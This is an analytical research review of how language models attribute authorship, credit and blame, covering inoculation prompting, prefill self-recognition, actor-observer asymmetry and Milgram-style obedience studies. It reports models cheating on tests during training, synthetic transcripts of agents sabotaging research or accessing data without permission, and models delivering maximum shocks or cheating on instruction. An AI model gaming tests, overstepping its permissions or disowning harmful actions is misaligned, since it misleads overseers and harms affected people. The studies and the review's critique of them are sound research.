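Instructions and incentives can also have similar effects on a model's internal state. In another experiment in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Claude models wrote a sentence while the prompt either told them to think about an unrelated word or offered them an incentive to do so. Both kinds of prompt affected how strongly the models represented the word.

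### What training under an instruction teaches

Instructed and uninstructed behaviour can also be compared through training. In inoculation prompting, researchers train a model on examples of bad behaviour with an instruction to behave that way, then remove the instruction when they use the model. *Inoculation Prompting* (2025) applied this to code that cheats on its tests. Models trained with the instruction cheated less afterwards than models trained without it, and instructions on unrelated subjects worked much worse. In *Countdown-Code* (2026), two Qwen models exploited a loophole almost every time during training, but hardly ever once the researchers removed the instruction.

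The models may learn to produce the ordered behaviour when the instruction is present. This is a simpler explanation than that they attribute the behaviour to whoever gave the order. Africa and Holmes (2026), in *Neologism Inoculation Prompting*, tested models trained with a version of the method that also includes examples of good behaviour. When they added the training instruction back to the prompt, 12% to 32% of the answers were misaligned in the cases where the test was informative.

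They also cite evidence that any fixed training prompt produces part of the benefit, and that sentences resembling the instruction can trigger the bad behaviour even when they mean the opposite. A model that had learned to behave badly only when ordered to should not do so in response to a sentence that forbids it.

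## Dividing credit and blame between the model, the user and others

Several parties usually contribute to the result of an assistant's work. The user makes a request, the model writes the commands, and other people and programs supply the files and tools. When researchers ask models to divide credit and blame among these parties, the answers depend on the role the prompt gives the model, whether the work succeeded and who else took part. They also depend on the question, because "who did this?" can mean at least four different things.

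### Four verdicts on one outcome

Suppose a user tells the office assistant to delete a folder called "old", and the model deletes it without looking inside. A colleague had moved the payroll there the day before, so the payroll is now gone.

- Who wrote the command? The model did, unless someone prefilled it.
- Who caused the loss? The request, the command and the colleague's move all did, because the payroll would still exist if any one of them hadn't happened.
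- Who is responsible? That depends on what each party could have known and prevented. The model could have listed the folder's contents first.
- Who is to blame? If the user had assured the model that the folder held nothing important, the model has some excuse, even though it could have checked.

*Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* (Yu, Kong and colleagues, 2026) takes its definitions of responsibility and blame from psychology. To be responsible for an event, a person must have helped cause it, but responsibility also depends on their control over the event and on mitigating factors such as coercion or ignorance. Blame requires responsibility, and also depends on whether the person deserves moral criticism after their justifications and excuses are considered.

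The earlier comparators and inverse dynamics models deal with causes, and self-recognition deals with authorship. Most of the studies below are about fault, responsibility or morality. They all rely on explicit answers or visible choices, so they reveal little about anything like a feeling of agency.

### Authorship claims that depend on success

Whether a model says it wrote something can depend on whether the work succeeded. In their study of prefills, Wang and colleagues had six models work on 50 tasks from SWE-bench, a benchmark of real software problems. They then loaded the transcripts back in as a model's own earlier turns and asked the model whether it had written them. Gemini and GPT-5.2 answered yes more often for successful runs than for failed ones. Claude Opus 4.6 answered no for nearly all the transcripts, including most of its own successes.

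Wang and colleagues suggest that these answers mix authorship with credit. That is plausible, but success is also real evidence about who did the work. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model solves 70% of the problems, the other models solve 50%, and half of the runs it sees are its own. The chance that a run is its own is then

0.7 / (0.7 + 0.5) = 58% if the run succeeded

0.3 / (0.3 + 0.5) = 38% if it failed

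A strong model that judges its own ability accurately would claim successes more often than failures, even without favouring itself. A weak model would be a better test, because it should treat failure as evidence that the run was its own. If it still preferred to claim the successes, it would be either taking undue credit or overestimating its ability. St. Amand and colleagues' finding that models often label good text as their own could have either explanation.

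Models also disown bad behaviour, though here too the evidence is hard to interpret. Wang and colleagues took 500 synthetic transcripts in which an AI agent does something seriously wrong, such as sabotaging research or accessing data without permission. They cut each transcript near the end and gave it to a model as its own history. When they asked Claude Opus 4.5 about the earlier messages, it denied having written them for 88% of the transcripts. This was correct, since a different model had generated them. But the researchers had no transcripts in which Opus 4.5 had misbehaved, so they couldn't tell whether it had detected another model's writing or would disown any behaviour that bad.

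When not asked directly, few models commented on the earlier actions. GPT-5.2 avoided continuing the bad behaviour in about 94% of cases, and Claude Haiku 4.5 in about 92%. But Opus 4.5 acknowledged the wrongdoing most often, in only about 48% of cases, and most models acknowledged it in fewer than 10%.

In another test, Opus 4.5 accepted fault for text it had not written. The researchers inserted answers that contradicted what the model normally said about ethics and power-seeking, for example that it is wrong to wake a niece for school. When they inserted these answers into its reasoning, Opus 4.5 returned to its usual answer 86.8% of the time, compared with 48.7% for harmless preferences. It almost never said that someone else had written the inserted text. When it objected openly, it criticised the question or treated the text as its own mistake. In the niece example, it said its first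 response had been overthinking.

So the same model can deny writing a transcript when asked who wrote it, yet apologise for inserted text when nobody asks. An apology such as "my previous answer was wrong" is poor evidence that a model has identified itself as the author, because the model may be accepting the authorship indicated by the turn markers and rejecting the content.

### The same failure from two sides

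People often blame their own failures on circumstances and other people's on character. Someone who arrives late points to the traffic, while the person waiting suspects laziness. Psychologists call this actor–observer asymmetry.

Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Taming Actor-Observer Asymmetry in Agents via Dialectical Alignment*, tested language models for this asymmetry with the Ambiguous Failure Benchmark, a set of 200 ambiguous failures. In a typical case, a program times out, and either the code or a slow server could be at fault. GPT-5.1 wrote the cases and was instructed to leave the true cause open. In half of them, an agent works for a human user, and the cause could be the agent's poor work or the user's unclear instructions. In the other half, one agent plans the work and another carries it out.

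Each model judged every case twice, once with a system prompt that made it the actor reflecting on its own failure, and once with a prompt that made it an outside observer. The rest of the context stayed the same. Each time, the model had to choose between an internal cause (a fault in the agent) and an external one. The table shows how often the model chose an external cause when it was the actor but an internal one when it was the observer, and how often it chose an internal cause in both roles.

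| Model | User cases: faulted only by the observer | User cases: faulted in both roles | Planner cases: faulted only by the observer | Planner cases: faulted in both roles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 5% | 94% | 23% | 42% |
| GPT-5 | 22% | 72% | 23% | 33% |
| GPT-5-mini | 17% | 79% | 23% | 32% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 13% | 83% | 31% | 31% |
| QwQ-32B | 18% | 74% | 25% | 28% |
| Qwen3-4B | 29% | 51% | 29% | 32% |

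Li and colleagues report that switching roles triggers the asymmetry in more than 20% of cases for most models. All six models exceed 20% when the agent works for a planner, but only GPT-5 and Qwen3-4B do when it works for a user.

Some of these changes could be chance, since a model may answer differently when it gets the same question twice. Random changes should go in both directions equally often, so a fairer measure subtracts the cases where only the actor faulted the agent:

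net effect of role = faulted only by the observer − faulted only by the actor

In the user cases, this gives 29 − 4 = 25 points for Qwen3-4B and 5 − 1 = 4 points for GPT-5.1. GPT-5.1's figure comes from six changed verdicts out of 100, and six coin tosses would split at least as unevenly about 22% of the time. GPT-5.1 therefore shows no clear asymmetry in the user cases but a large one in the planner cases (23 to 3).

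The more striking result for GPT-5.1 is that it never chose an external cause in both roles when a user was involved, but did so in 32% of the planner cases. Chat training may discourage models from faulting users, which would lead them to accept blame they would assign to another program. But the two sets contain different failures, and the user cases may make the agent look more at fault. The other models also faulted the agent in both roles in at least half of the user cases, which fits either explanation. Because Li and colleagues deliberately left the true cause open, the data can't show whether 94% is too high. Relabelling the user as a planner without changing anything else would show whether the other party's identity matters.

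The experiment also doesn't test how models judge their own actions, because the system prompt assigned them the actor's role in tasks they had not performed. A model that has read many accounts of failure may have learned how people in each position talk, and could produce the asymmetry by imitating them. Khullar and colleagues' work on self-attribution bias comes closer to testing self-judgement, because the models rated code they had written.

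### Failures with a known cause

Li and colleagues also built a test in which every failure has a cause they can check. One program retrieves evidence, such as passages from a financial report or parts of a database's structure, and a second uses it to answer a question. The researchers label a failure external if the necessary evidence is missing, because the second program can't be expected to answer correctly without it, and internal if the evidence is there but the answer is wrong. Correct answers get a third label.

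Untrained models did poorly at this. When prompted to take both roles, three models of different sizes chose the right label in 43% to 55% of the finance cases and 34% to 56% of the database cases. Guessing among the three labels would be right about 33% of the time. Swapping the roles changed the verdict in 18% to 53% of the finance cases.

The researchers then trained a model with 4 billion parameters, which they call ReTAS, to reason in three steps. It first gives the explanation its role suggests, then checks that explanation against the evidence, and finally settles on a verdict. The training examples started from opposite roles and had to reach the same verdict. Reinforcement learning followed, with the reward

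R = format + 2 × attribution + 4 × answer

where the three terms reward the three-step format, the right label and the right final answer.

ReTAS chose the right label in 71.2% of the finance cases and 61.4% of the database cases. In 5.4% of the finance cases and 10.2% of the database cases, it excused the agent when judging as the actor but faulted the agent when judging as an observer. The least biased untrained model did so in 13.5% and 10.4%, so training clearly reduced the bias in finance but hardly changed it in the database cases. ReTAS was also trained on these kinds of problem while the other models were not, so some of its accuracy probably comes from familiarity. The reward for attribution did matter, because the asymmetry rose to 16.8% and 27.2% when the researchers left it out.

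ReTAS also uses its attribution to decide whether to search for more evidence, revise its reasoning or confirm the answer. Similarly, an agent could question an instruction that led to a bad outcome, but revise its own plan if that was the cause.

When a wrong answer is labeled external because the agent lacked evidence, the agent would still bear some responsibility for it by Yu and colleagues' definition. The agent did not cause the gap in the evidence, but it could have said that the evidence was missing instead of answering, and that choice was within its control.

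### Sharing the result of a joint choice

In Okada, Garg and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLM Agents Compromise Like Humans?*, the models did act before they judged. Their task was a foraging game that 764 people had already played. A player chooses one of nine locations. Locations further along offer more reward but a higher risk that a predator will attack, and players have to learn the risk by experience. After 120 rounds alone, each player is paired with another for 60 rounds. Both choose without seeing the other's choice in that round, and the pair forages at the midpoint:

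joint location = (own location + partner's location) / 2

If one player picks 7 and the other picks 3, they forage at 5 and share the rewards and losses equally. After each round, each player divides the credit for a harvest, or the blame for an attack, between themselves and their partner on a scale from 0 to 1. Because both choices count equally towards the midpoint, the researchers know how much each player contributed.

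The 800 artificial players were all copies of Llama-3.3-70B, grouped in 400 pairs, with prompts that described them as risk-averse, risk-neutral or risk-seeking. People claimed more credit for harvests than blame for attacks, with an average gap of 0.081. The Llama agents showed the same bias, with a smaller gap of 0.031.

People and agents both took more responsibility when they had made the riskier choice. For people, this link was stronger after an attack (a slope of 0.066) than after a harvest (0.042), so bold players accepted more of the blame for an attack and cautious players deflected it. For agents, the link was weaker after an attack (0.036) than after a harvest (0.049). The agents were less biased towards themselves overall, but after an attack their verdicts depended less on who had taken the bigger risk.

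Okada and colleagues also examined whether these judgements of responsibility were related to the players' behaviour. They used each player's choices to estimate a weight, w, that measures how much the player takes the partner's outcome into account. People with a higher w had a smaller gap between credit and blame (r = −0.25). The correlation was weaker among the agents (r = −0.15), and it practically disappeared when the researchers controlled for how far apart the two partners' choices were (r = −0.04). They conclude that the agents' judgements of responsibility are largely separate from their willingness to compromise, and warn against relying on such reports to oversee groups of agents.

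The warning is sensible, but the contrast with people is modest. A correlation of −0.25 accounts for only about 6% of the variation among the human players. These correlations also compare players rather than rounds, so they can't show whether accepting blame in one round changes a player's next choice. People did respond to their partner's latest move, while any response by the agents was too weak for the researchers to detect, which is one sign that agents react less to each other from round to round.

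Another reason not to generalise is that the 800 agents were all one model with three kinds of persona, which makes them much less varied than 764 people. The personas also stated the agent's attitude to risk and its intention to seek or avoid it, so when an agent with a risk-seeking persona chose a dangerous location, the prompt had already specified much of that choice. The responsibility scale covered only the agent and its partner, so the agent could not assign any blame to whoever wrote its persona.

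### How models judge people who act under orders

Yu and colleagues studied how models judge people in chains of command. In one of their stories, a general tells a platoon leader to order an artillery strike on either of two abandoned buildings, A or B. Workers are cleaning inside A. The general doesn't know this, but the platoon leader and the soldier who receives the platoon leader's order do. The platoon leader orders a strike on A, which injures the workers. The model must rate the responsibility and blame of the general, the platoon leader and the soldier as none, low, medium or high.

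The stories vary five things that affect human judgements: whether a person intended the action, acted voluntarily, could foresee the outcome, could have prevented it and had a duty to prevent it. An order mainly affects voluntariness, which Yu and colleagues define as acting without coercion, authority or situational pressure. In the story, voluntariness varies separately from the other factors. The general acted freely but didn't foresee the injuries, while the soldier foresaw them but was under orders. The platoon leader was ordered to strike something but chose A knowing who was inside, and so has the weakest excuse.

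The full benchmark has 7,639 questions in Chinese and English, some based on such stories and others on real conflicts that people described on Reddit. Yu and colleagues tested 32 language models. The models' answers agreed with human judgements to some extent but far from completely, and larger models tended to agree more. The human judgements came from two psychology experts, who at first gave the same answer to 86.8% of the questions. The researchers kept only those questions, so the benchmark leaves out the cases that people find hardest to judge.

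Yu and colleagues also looked for the five factors inside models. They trained probes on the activations from which a model produces its verdict, and for the invented stories they tested each probe on a type of story it hadn't seen. They then steered the model along each factor's direction, after removing its overlap with the other factors' directions. For comparison, they used random directions and directions from probes trained on shuffled labels. The probes detected some of the factors, and steering changed the verdicts as psychological theory predicts for these harmful situations, where strengthening a factor should increase responsibility or blame and weakening it should reduce them.

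The probes may partly detect the model's verdict. The researchers took the activations just before the model writes "high" or "low". People who act freely tend to receive more blame, so a probe for voluntariness could score well by detecting that "high" is coming. Steering along such a direction would raise the verdict without changing how the model represents the order. Removing the shared part of the five directions helps, because all five should push the verdict the same way, but may not remove the problem entirely. Measuring voluntariness earlier, while the model processes the story, would be more convincing.

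Even a perfect result would only show how a model judges other people. A model that excuses a soldier because of an order has learned something about how people judge soldiers, but it might not apply the same rule to its own actions, or might never face a case where the rule is relevant.

### Milgram's experiment with models

In Stanley Milgram's experiment, published in 1963, an experimenter told participants to give a stranger increasingly strong electric shocks for wrong answers in a memory test. The shocks were fake, but the participants didn't know that, and 65% of them continued to the maximum. One common explanation is that they saw the experimenter, rather than themselves, as responsible.

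In *Open-source LLMs administer maximum electric shocks in a Milgram-like obedience experiment*, Pihlakas and Dagohoy (2026) put 11 open-weight models in the participant's position. The experimenter and the learner were scripted. The shock machine had 12 buttons, and each time the learner made a mistake, the experimenter told the model to press the next one. The model had to begin its reply with "PRESSED" or "REFUSE". If it refused, the experimenter insisted, up to five times per trial.

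The study varied three things, which gave eight conditions with 30 trials per model in each. The software either kept the model's comments in the conversation or deleted everything except the two action words. The experimenter's final demand either included a threat to shut the model down or didn't. In half of the conditions, the software wrote "PRESSED" into the model's turn on every second punishment without consulting the model.

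The threat made the least difference of the three. Added up over all the models, the results without it were as follows.

| Model's comments | Presses written by the software | Trials that reached the final shock |
|---|---|---|
| Kept | No | 65 of 330 (20%) |
| Deleted | No | 105 of 330 (32%) |
| Kept | Every second one | 101 of 330 (31%) |
| Deleted | Every second one | 123 of 330 (37%) |

The first row is closest to Milgram's procedure, and its 20% is far below his 65%. Three models produced 63 of the 65 final shocks: LFM2-24B in 28 of its 30 trials, gpt-oss-20B in 20 and Gemma-3n in 15. Kimi-K2.5 never gave the final shock in any condition. Pihlakas and Dagohoy say that most models reached or approached the maximum. That is true if we count only each model's most obedient trial, but the average trial in this condition stopped at about the seventh button. They report no significance tests.

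Deleting the comments had a large effect on some models. In the two conditions without a threat or inserted presses, DeepSeek-V3 never reached the final shock when its comments stayed in the conversation, but reached it in 18 of 30 trials when they were deleted. The earlier comments seem to have helped it refuse later, perhaps because a refusal follows more naturally from a stated doubt.

The presses written by the software are prefills, so they could show whether a model treats an action in its own turn as its own. But the result is hard to interpret that way because the software pressed every second button, which left the model only half as many chances to refuse. More trials should therefore reach the end even if the inserted presses did not influence the model.

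Some of the obedience also came from the software. The gpt-oss models often ignored the required format, and the program discarded those replies and asked again. Pihlakas and Dagohoy suspect that most of them were refusals. For gpt-oss-20B, about 40% of replies in the condition closest to Milgram's were invalid, so some of its shocks probably followed a discarded refusal. The model still wrote "PRESSED" in the end, but the program had a large part in causing the shock because it counted only that answer, so the model isn't solely to blame.

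Pihlakas and Dagohoy mention the idea that authority spreads responsibility when they discuss Milgram's participants. They didn't ask the models who was responsible, and measured only the models' presses and refusals. They also noticed signs of distress in the models' replies but haven't yet counted them.

In a second experiment, Ziv Ben-Zion and colleagues at the University of Haifa gave a digital version of Milgram's task to two versions of ChatGPT, Gemini and Kimi. According to CTech's interview with Ben-Zion, *The AI agents knew it was immoral, and yet they did it*, 79% of 80 runs continued to 450 volts, which the models had reason to think was lethal. If a model objected that it was an AI, the researchers told it to imagine being human.

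That instruction weakens the comparison with people. Milgram's experiment is famous, and a model playing a human participant in it may well reproduce the ending described in its training data. The instruction may also help explain why the figure is so much higher than Pihlakas and Dagohoy's, though the two studies also used different models and procedures.

Afterwards, Ben-Zion's team asked the models to rate the morality of what they had done. The models rated 450 volts as worse than 300, and 300 as worse than 15. Ben-Zion concludes that the models understood they were doing wrong and did it anyway. The ratings show that a model can rank the acts correctly when asked, but it is less certain whether it applied that ranking while pressing the buttons. The ratings also don't show how responsible the models considered themselves. A soldier can consider an order terrible and still think that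 the officer is responsible. Ben-Zion mentions no question about responsibility.

### The missing free-choice condition

Researchers can tell whether orders change how a model attributes an outcome only if they also test the model when it brings about the same outcome by choice. Caspar and colleagues made this comparison in people, who rated themselves much less responsible when following orders. Neither Pihlakas and Dagohoy's eight conditions nor the Haifa experiment, as Ben-Zion describes it, includes such a comparison.

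Other studies of obedience have parts of the design. *Obedience to Unsafe Clinical Instructions* tested 20 language models on about ten million medical decisions, with safe and unsafe options. It compared six pressure conditions with a control that applied no pressure. In one pressure condition, a superior gave an explicit command. In another, the prompt included an assurance that accountability lay elsewhere. The accountability condition manipulates responsibility directly, which the Milgram-type experiments don't do. But the prompt specifies where responsibility lies, and the study scores the model's choices, so a change in those choices wouldn't show how the model itself divides responsibility.

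*Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* gave people and language models the same instructions from someone who stood to gain from cheating. Both almost always complied when asked to be honest. When told to cheat fully, the models overwhelmingly complied, while people were much more likely to refuse and report honestly, even though complying earned them money. The models may have treated the dishonesty as the instructor's and not their own, or they may have been trained to follow instructions. The study's measure of compliance can't distinguish between these explanations.

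Götz, Mitschke and Eder (2023), in *Conflict experience and resolution underlying obedience to authority*, had an experimenter instruct participants to shred bugs in an altered coffee grinder. One group faced demands to do it, while the experimenter reminded the other group that they were free to choose. Researchers could use a similar control with language models by keeping the buttons and the learner the same, but having the experimenter name the button in one condition and letting the model choose it in the other.

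Severe shocks would be a poor choice of outcome, because a model free to refuse might never press the last button, leaving no free presses to compare with the ordered ones. With a small loss of money, as in Caspar and colleagues' first experiment, the model would be more likely to choose freely what it was also ordered to do. The researchers would compare only trials with the same button and the same consequence, and ask the model to rate its own responsibility and the experimenter's separately. If it had to divide a single total, as in the foraging game, giving more responsibility to someone else would always leave less for itself.

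Lehr and colleagues' essay experiment with GPT-4o is still the closest published comparison, but they didn't ask the model whose doing the essay was.

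## What would count as reduced ownership in a machine

If someone ran the missing comparison, they might find that a model rates itself less responsible for an outcome when it acts on an order. The lower rating could reflect reduced ownership. It could also be correct, because a user who orders something carries part of the responsibility. The model might also be less certain after an order, or might repeat what people tend to say in such situations. Distinguishing these explanations requires criteria beyond the lower rating.

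### Six criteria

A state inside a model would count as reduced ownership, in the functional sense, if it met six criteria:

- Command: the state weakens when the system acts on an order, while its causal part in the outcome stays the same.
- Consequences: the state affects how the system later attributes, evaluates or repairs the outcome.
- Wording: the state depends on having received an order, and not on the particular words of the order.
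- Generality: the state appears in tasks other than the one where researchers found it.
- Confidence: the state differs from lower certainty.
- Responsibility: the state differs from a correct judgement that the user is responsible.

The command criterion comes from the definition of reduced ownership. It rules out cases like the robot whose overseer pushes it along whenever it disobeys. That robot's own action has less effect when it is under orders, so a weaker registration is accurate.

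A system's position in a process can also make it appear to excuse itself. *Audit Without Verification* (2026) describes chains of AI agents divided between companies. With three companies, GPT agents were right about 13.4% of the faults that began in their own company and 44.3% of those that began elsewhere. Among agents at the same position, however, the company boundary made no difference. An agent at the point where a fault enters sees it arrive in its incoming material, so it attributes the fault to someone earlier in the chain.

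The consequences criterion excludes differences that a probe can detect but the system never uses. In people, "I was only following orders" matters largely because it may change what they do next, such as whether they try to undo the harm.

The input text and the weights together determine a language model's activations, so no state in the model can be wholly independent of an instruction's wording. The wording criterion therefore requires only that different phrasings of the same order produce the same state, and that the same words not produce it when they order someone else to act.

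It matters whether the state appears across different kinds of task, because one that appeared only in shock experiments might reflect the model's training text about Milgram. Luikham compared instructed and spontaneous deception in one model, using scenarios that another model generated, so even a clear result would leave most tasks untested.

Confidence and ownership can vary separately. A surgeon can be unsure about a cut and still know that they made it. Lower confidence and reduced ownership also change a model's probabilities in different ways. Suppose a model gives a probability of 0.9 that it caused one event and 0.1 that it caused another. Lower confidence moves both towards 0.5, perhaps to 0.7 and 0.3. A weaker tendency to attribute events to itself lowers both, and the same shift in log-odds that takes 0.9 to 0.7 takes 0.1 to about 0.03.

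Testing the responsibility criterion requires cases where one party gives the order and another is at fault. Suppose the model wrongly tells a user that a folder is a duplicate, and the user therefore orders it to delete the folder. Most of the fault lies with the model, and a system that judges responsibility correctly would assign most of the fault to itself. If it still registered the deletion more weakly, the order itself would be the more likely reason.

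### How the candidates do

Researchers have found, or could look for, at least six things in language models that resemble reduced ownership. Nobody has tested any of them by comparing the same action with and without an order, so the conclusions below rest on indirect evidence.

| Candidate | Seems to meet | Seems to fail | Untested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weaker match between intention and output | consequences, confidence, responsibility | command | wording, generality |
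| Lower prior on self-causation | confidence, responsibility | none | command, consequences, wording, generality |
| Tag for whose goal it is | confidence | responsibility | command, consequences, wording, generality |
| "Foreign text" signal | generality, responsibility | command, consequences, confidence | wording |
| Weaker self-favouring bias | consequences | none | command, wording, generality, confidence, responsibility |
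| Verbal disclaimer | none | wording, responsibility | command, consequences, generality, confidence |

### A weaker match, and text that seems foreign

Asvin G. and Lindsey found that Llama's report of whether someone had prefilled its answer depended on comparing the answer with a stored request. This comparison did not rely on the model's representations of surprise and uncertainty. The match between intention and output therefore affects whether the model later attributes the output to itself, and it is distinct from confidence.

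In *Emergent Language as an Approach to Conscious AI*, Wu and Xiao (2026) found a similar check in small learning agents with almost no exposure to human language. Two agents had to coordinate, but each could observe only its own state, so they exchanged messages from a vocabulary of seven tokens. An echo channel returned each agent's message, sometimes altered. The agents learned to detect when the echo differed from what they had meant to send.

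Wu and Xiao ran several controls to separate what the agents learned from what the environment gave them. In one, the echo came from the same agent in a different episode, which preserved the echo's statistics but made it useless as feedback. In another, both agents' messages arrived in random order without labels, so nothing marked either as "self". Wu and Xiao also measured how much an agent's next message after a mismatch helped its partner, which is close to measuring repair.

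The command criterion is a problem for this candidate. "Delete the folder called old" gives the model a more definite plan than "free up some space", so the output should match the plan at least as well under an order. An extension of Wu and Xiao's game could check this by letting the partner dictate the message. If the agent then corrected fewer garbled messages, even though the partner needed the corrections just as much, that would look like reduced ownership. But a weaker match would not explain it, since the agent would have to detect the mismatch and then do less about it.

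The "foreign text" signal is the rise in a model's uncertainty when it processes text it would not have written. It has the same problem, because a model that follows an order still writes the command itself. The signal might rise if the order called for something the model would rarely write, but it would then reflect how unusual the action was. The signal also can't meet the confidence criterion, because it is a rise in uncertainty. Nor does low uncertainty make a model claim a text as its own, since Llama-3.1-70B predicts the Declaration of Independence with very low uncertainty and still denies having written it.

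### A lower prior on self-causation

That last result comes from *The Assistant as a Privileged Persona* (Asvin G., 2026), which asked Llama to play 22 characters, including a librarian, a pirate and a dragon. Each character summarised 30 news articles in one sentence each. The model then read the summaries, either as one of the characters or as its usual assistant, and judged whether it had written them.

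As the assistant, it gave an average probability of 0.89 to having written the librarian's summaries and 0.05 to the pirate's. The judgements between characters were lopsided. As the pirate, it gave 0.97 to having written the dragon's summaries, but as the dragon it gave only 0.30 to the pirate's. For the more distinctive characters, the best predictor was how much more certain the model was about the text as that character than as the assistant. Asvin G. interprets this as a rough Bayesian test with the assistant as the alternative author:

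log odds of "self" = log prior odds + log P(text | self) − log P(text | assistant)

The evidence is correlational, and the prediction for characters left out of the fit was only moderate (r = 0.47). But the formula shows how an order could reduce ownership, which is by lowering the prior. All of Asvin G.'s manipulations change the last two terms instead.

Lowering the prior for "self" from 0.5 to 0.2 subtracts 1.39 from the log odds, however strong the evidence is. If the evidence favours "self" by 3 to 1, the probability falls from 0.75 to 0.43. If it favours "self" by 1,000 to 1, the probability falls only from 0.999 to 0.996. An experiment that asks a model about a command plainly visible in its own turn would miss the effect, so the experiment needs to use outcomes whose cause is uncertain.

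A lower prior would count as reduced ownership because it would weaken self-attribution without any change in the evidence, and so without good reason. Other findings suggest that context can shift such a prior. Li and colleagues describe assigned roles as priors that shape reasoning, and switching a model from actor to observer changed whom it blamed, though neither role involved an order.

### A tag for whose goal it is

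A model could mark a goal as the user's or its own, and Luikham's data contain a possible starting point for studying this. Luikham computed a direction for deception in each setting, instructed and spontaneous, and another for the setting itself. The two deception directions became more alike after he removed the setting direction. Llama's activations therefore differ between the settings in a way that partly overlaps with deception, but this difference may reflect only the visible instruction.

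In an exploratory comparison by Shkolnikov, a score addressed to the model affected its answers more than its character's gains did, which hints that a model's answers depend partly on whose goal is at stake.

Even a well-confirmed tag would only record the source. A model needs this record to judge correctly that the user is responsible, so keeping it doesn't amount to disowning the outcome. The tag would contribute to reduced ownership only if it weakened something else, such as the effort the model puts into repair. Researchers could test for this in cases where the source doesn't change the best response. For example, an email sent to the wrong person should be recalled whoever asked for it to be sent. If a model recalls it less often when the tag reads "user", the tag is affecting repair as well as recording the source.

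### Milder self-favouring and disclaimers

Models judge their own actions more leniently than the same actions in a user turn, as Khullar and colleagues showed. Reduced ownership should make them less lenient after an order:

leniency = rating in the model's own turn − rating in a user turn

effect of the order = leniency after a free choice − leniency after an order

The order has an effect only if the second difference is reliably above zero. Kong and colleagues set the same requirement for binding studies, where researchers sometimes find an effect in one condition but not in another and wrongly conclude that the conditions differ.

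This candidate meets the consequences criterion, since how harsh a review is can decide whether faulty code gets merged. One result already suggests that instructions don't remove the bias. Khullar and colleagues' insecure patches followed unsafe comments that the researchers had planted in the code. Models still approved the patches more readily as their own, even though someone else had supplied the harmful part of the action.

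Other influences could hide the effect or imitate it. A model may rate an ordered action highly because it did what the user asked. It may also use less of the rating scale, which would shrink any gap between ratings. Okada and colleagues found a smaller gap between credit and blame in Llama agents than in people, but the agents also used a narrower range of the scale. Agents that had made the safer choice claimed 0.434 of the credit and accepted 0.430 of the blame, so almost all of the gap came from agents that had made the riskier choice. An order that merely made agents more cautious could therefore reduce the gap.

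A disclaimer such as "I only did what you told me" is the easiest sign of reduced ownership to collect, but also the weakest, because human writing is full of such sentences and models change how they describe themselves to suit the context. *Who Put the I in AI?* (2026) reports three incompatible self-descriptions from one OLMo chat model, depending on how the prompt was framed. The model denied being conscious in 23 of 25 answers, mostly in stock phrases, but a diary prompt produced text that read as if a person had written it.

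*A Sense of Proprioception in Language Models* (Geiping, 2026) sets out conditions under which a model's report of its own internal state would deserve more trust. The state must exist whether or not the model reports it, an observer with full access to the model must be able to check it, and it must not be visible in the model's text. Natural changes in the state must also change the report, even when the visible input stays the same. Geiping's example is a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token to a few of its many sub-networks. One could ask which of 256 sub-networks in a certain layer ranked highest for the word "cat". The question has a definite answer that nobody could guess from the text, and Geiping shows that models can learn to answer such questions.

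No one can yet check the statement "I felt less like the author of that" in the same way, because no one knows which state it should describe. Geiping's last condition is also hard to apply to orders, because if the text is fixed, researchers can change the state only by retraining the model or intervening in its activations.

### Three hard cases

In the first case, a user orders the model to do what it would have done anyway. The plan, command and outcome are the same as they would be without the order, so a comparator should register no difference, but a source tag should still read "user".

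Human data suggest that orders reduce ownership even when they match what the person wanted to do. In *Obedience induces agentic shifts by increasing the perceived time between own action*, Akyüz, Marien and colleagues (2024) repeated the financial version of the coercion experiment online, with orders from a recorded voice. When free to choose, their 42 participants took money from the other person in only about a quarter of trials, and 11 never did. Orders to leave the money alone therefore mostly agreed with what people wanted, while orders to take it mostly did not. If the effect on binding came from overriding people's wishes, it should have been larger for orders to take the money, but it was about the same for both. This evidence is indirect, because the study didn't analyse each person's preferences. Still, a machine state that weakened only when orders went against the model's preference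 would look more like a signal of conflict than like reduced ownership.

The second case is an action that the software prefills but that the model would have chosen itself. If the match is exact, no internal state can distinguish the prefill from the model's own text, so the model may register the action as its own without having caused it, which is the opposite of reduced ownership. This case is also a useful control, because if researchers found a weaker state after an identical prefill, the transcript must have contained some cue other than authorship, such as a hidden formatting tag. An exact match is harder to arrange with models that reason before acting, because the prefilled action arrives without the reasoning that would have led to it.

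In the third case, the office assistant deletes a folder without being asked, and the user later writes, "That was my decision, not yours." The model computed its activations for the delete command before it received this message, so the message can change only how the model processes the record afterwards. Shkolnikov uses the term "deferred commitment" for cases where researchers mistake a later report of a choice for evidence of an earlier one. In his guessing game, once a sampled choice was in the conversation, the model's later answers agreed with it about 99% of the time, and the model also built its explanations around that choice.

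A model that accepts the user's claim that the deletion was ordered may be changing its judgement of agency or just agreeing with the user. Researchers who want to know how the model registered the deletion have to test it before the user makes the claim. If the claim is false, a model that judges agency well would also detect that the record contains no such order.

### Objections

A model's free condition only has to be free of an instruction in the context, not of training. Some doubt that a model can have a free condition. Shkolnikov's argument about where objectives come from supports this doubt, and Keshet (2026), in *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing*, adds that randomness creates variation without authorship. But the free condition in human experiments is relative too. In Akyüz and colleagues' study, people who began with free trials took money in 36% of them. People who had first followed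 orders took money in only 14% of their free trials, and felt less autonomous during them than the first group did.

If a model favours one option at 99%, its training has nearly determined its "free" choice, much as an instruction would. If it is indifferent, random sampling determines the result. Neither extreme is a convincing example of the model choosing, so an experiment should include preferences of various strengths and check whether the effect depends on them.

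Another objection is that the model only simulates a character, so any reduced ownership would belong to the character. Philosophers disagree about where such a system's mind would be, if it had one. According to *We Built a Mirror and Mistook It for a Mind* (2026), Keeling and Street argue that minds at the level of the character are real, while Simon argues that a conscious transformer would have its experience at the level of the underlying computation. *The Role of Self-Concept In Language Models* (2026) describes work in which "I" could refer to a single conversation, the weights, the persona, the model with its surrounding software or a whole family of models. In that work, changing what "I" refers to could affect behaviour as much as changing the model's goals.

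The criteria apply at any of these levels, as long as researchers say which one they mean. A model playing a soldier might disown its actions because soldiers in stories do. Researchers could test how far the state depends on the role by running the same task with several characters and with only the default assistant. If the state appeared only with the soldier, "portrayal of reduced ownership" would describe it better. If it appeared with every character and changed how the system repaired its mistakes, the fact that the default assistant is also a character would hardly matter for the functional question.

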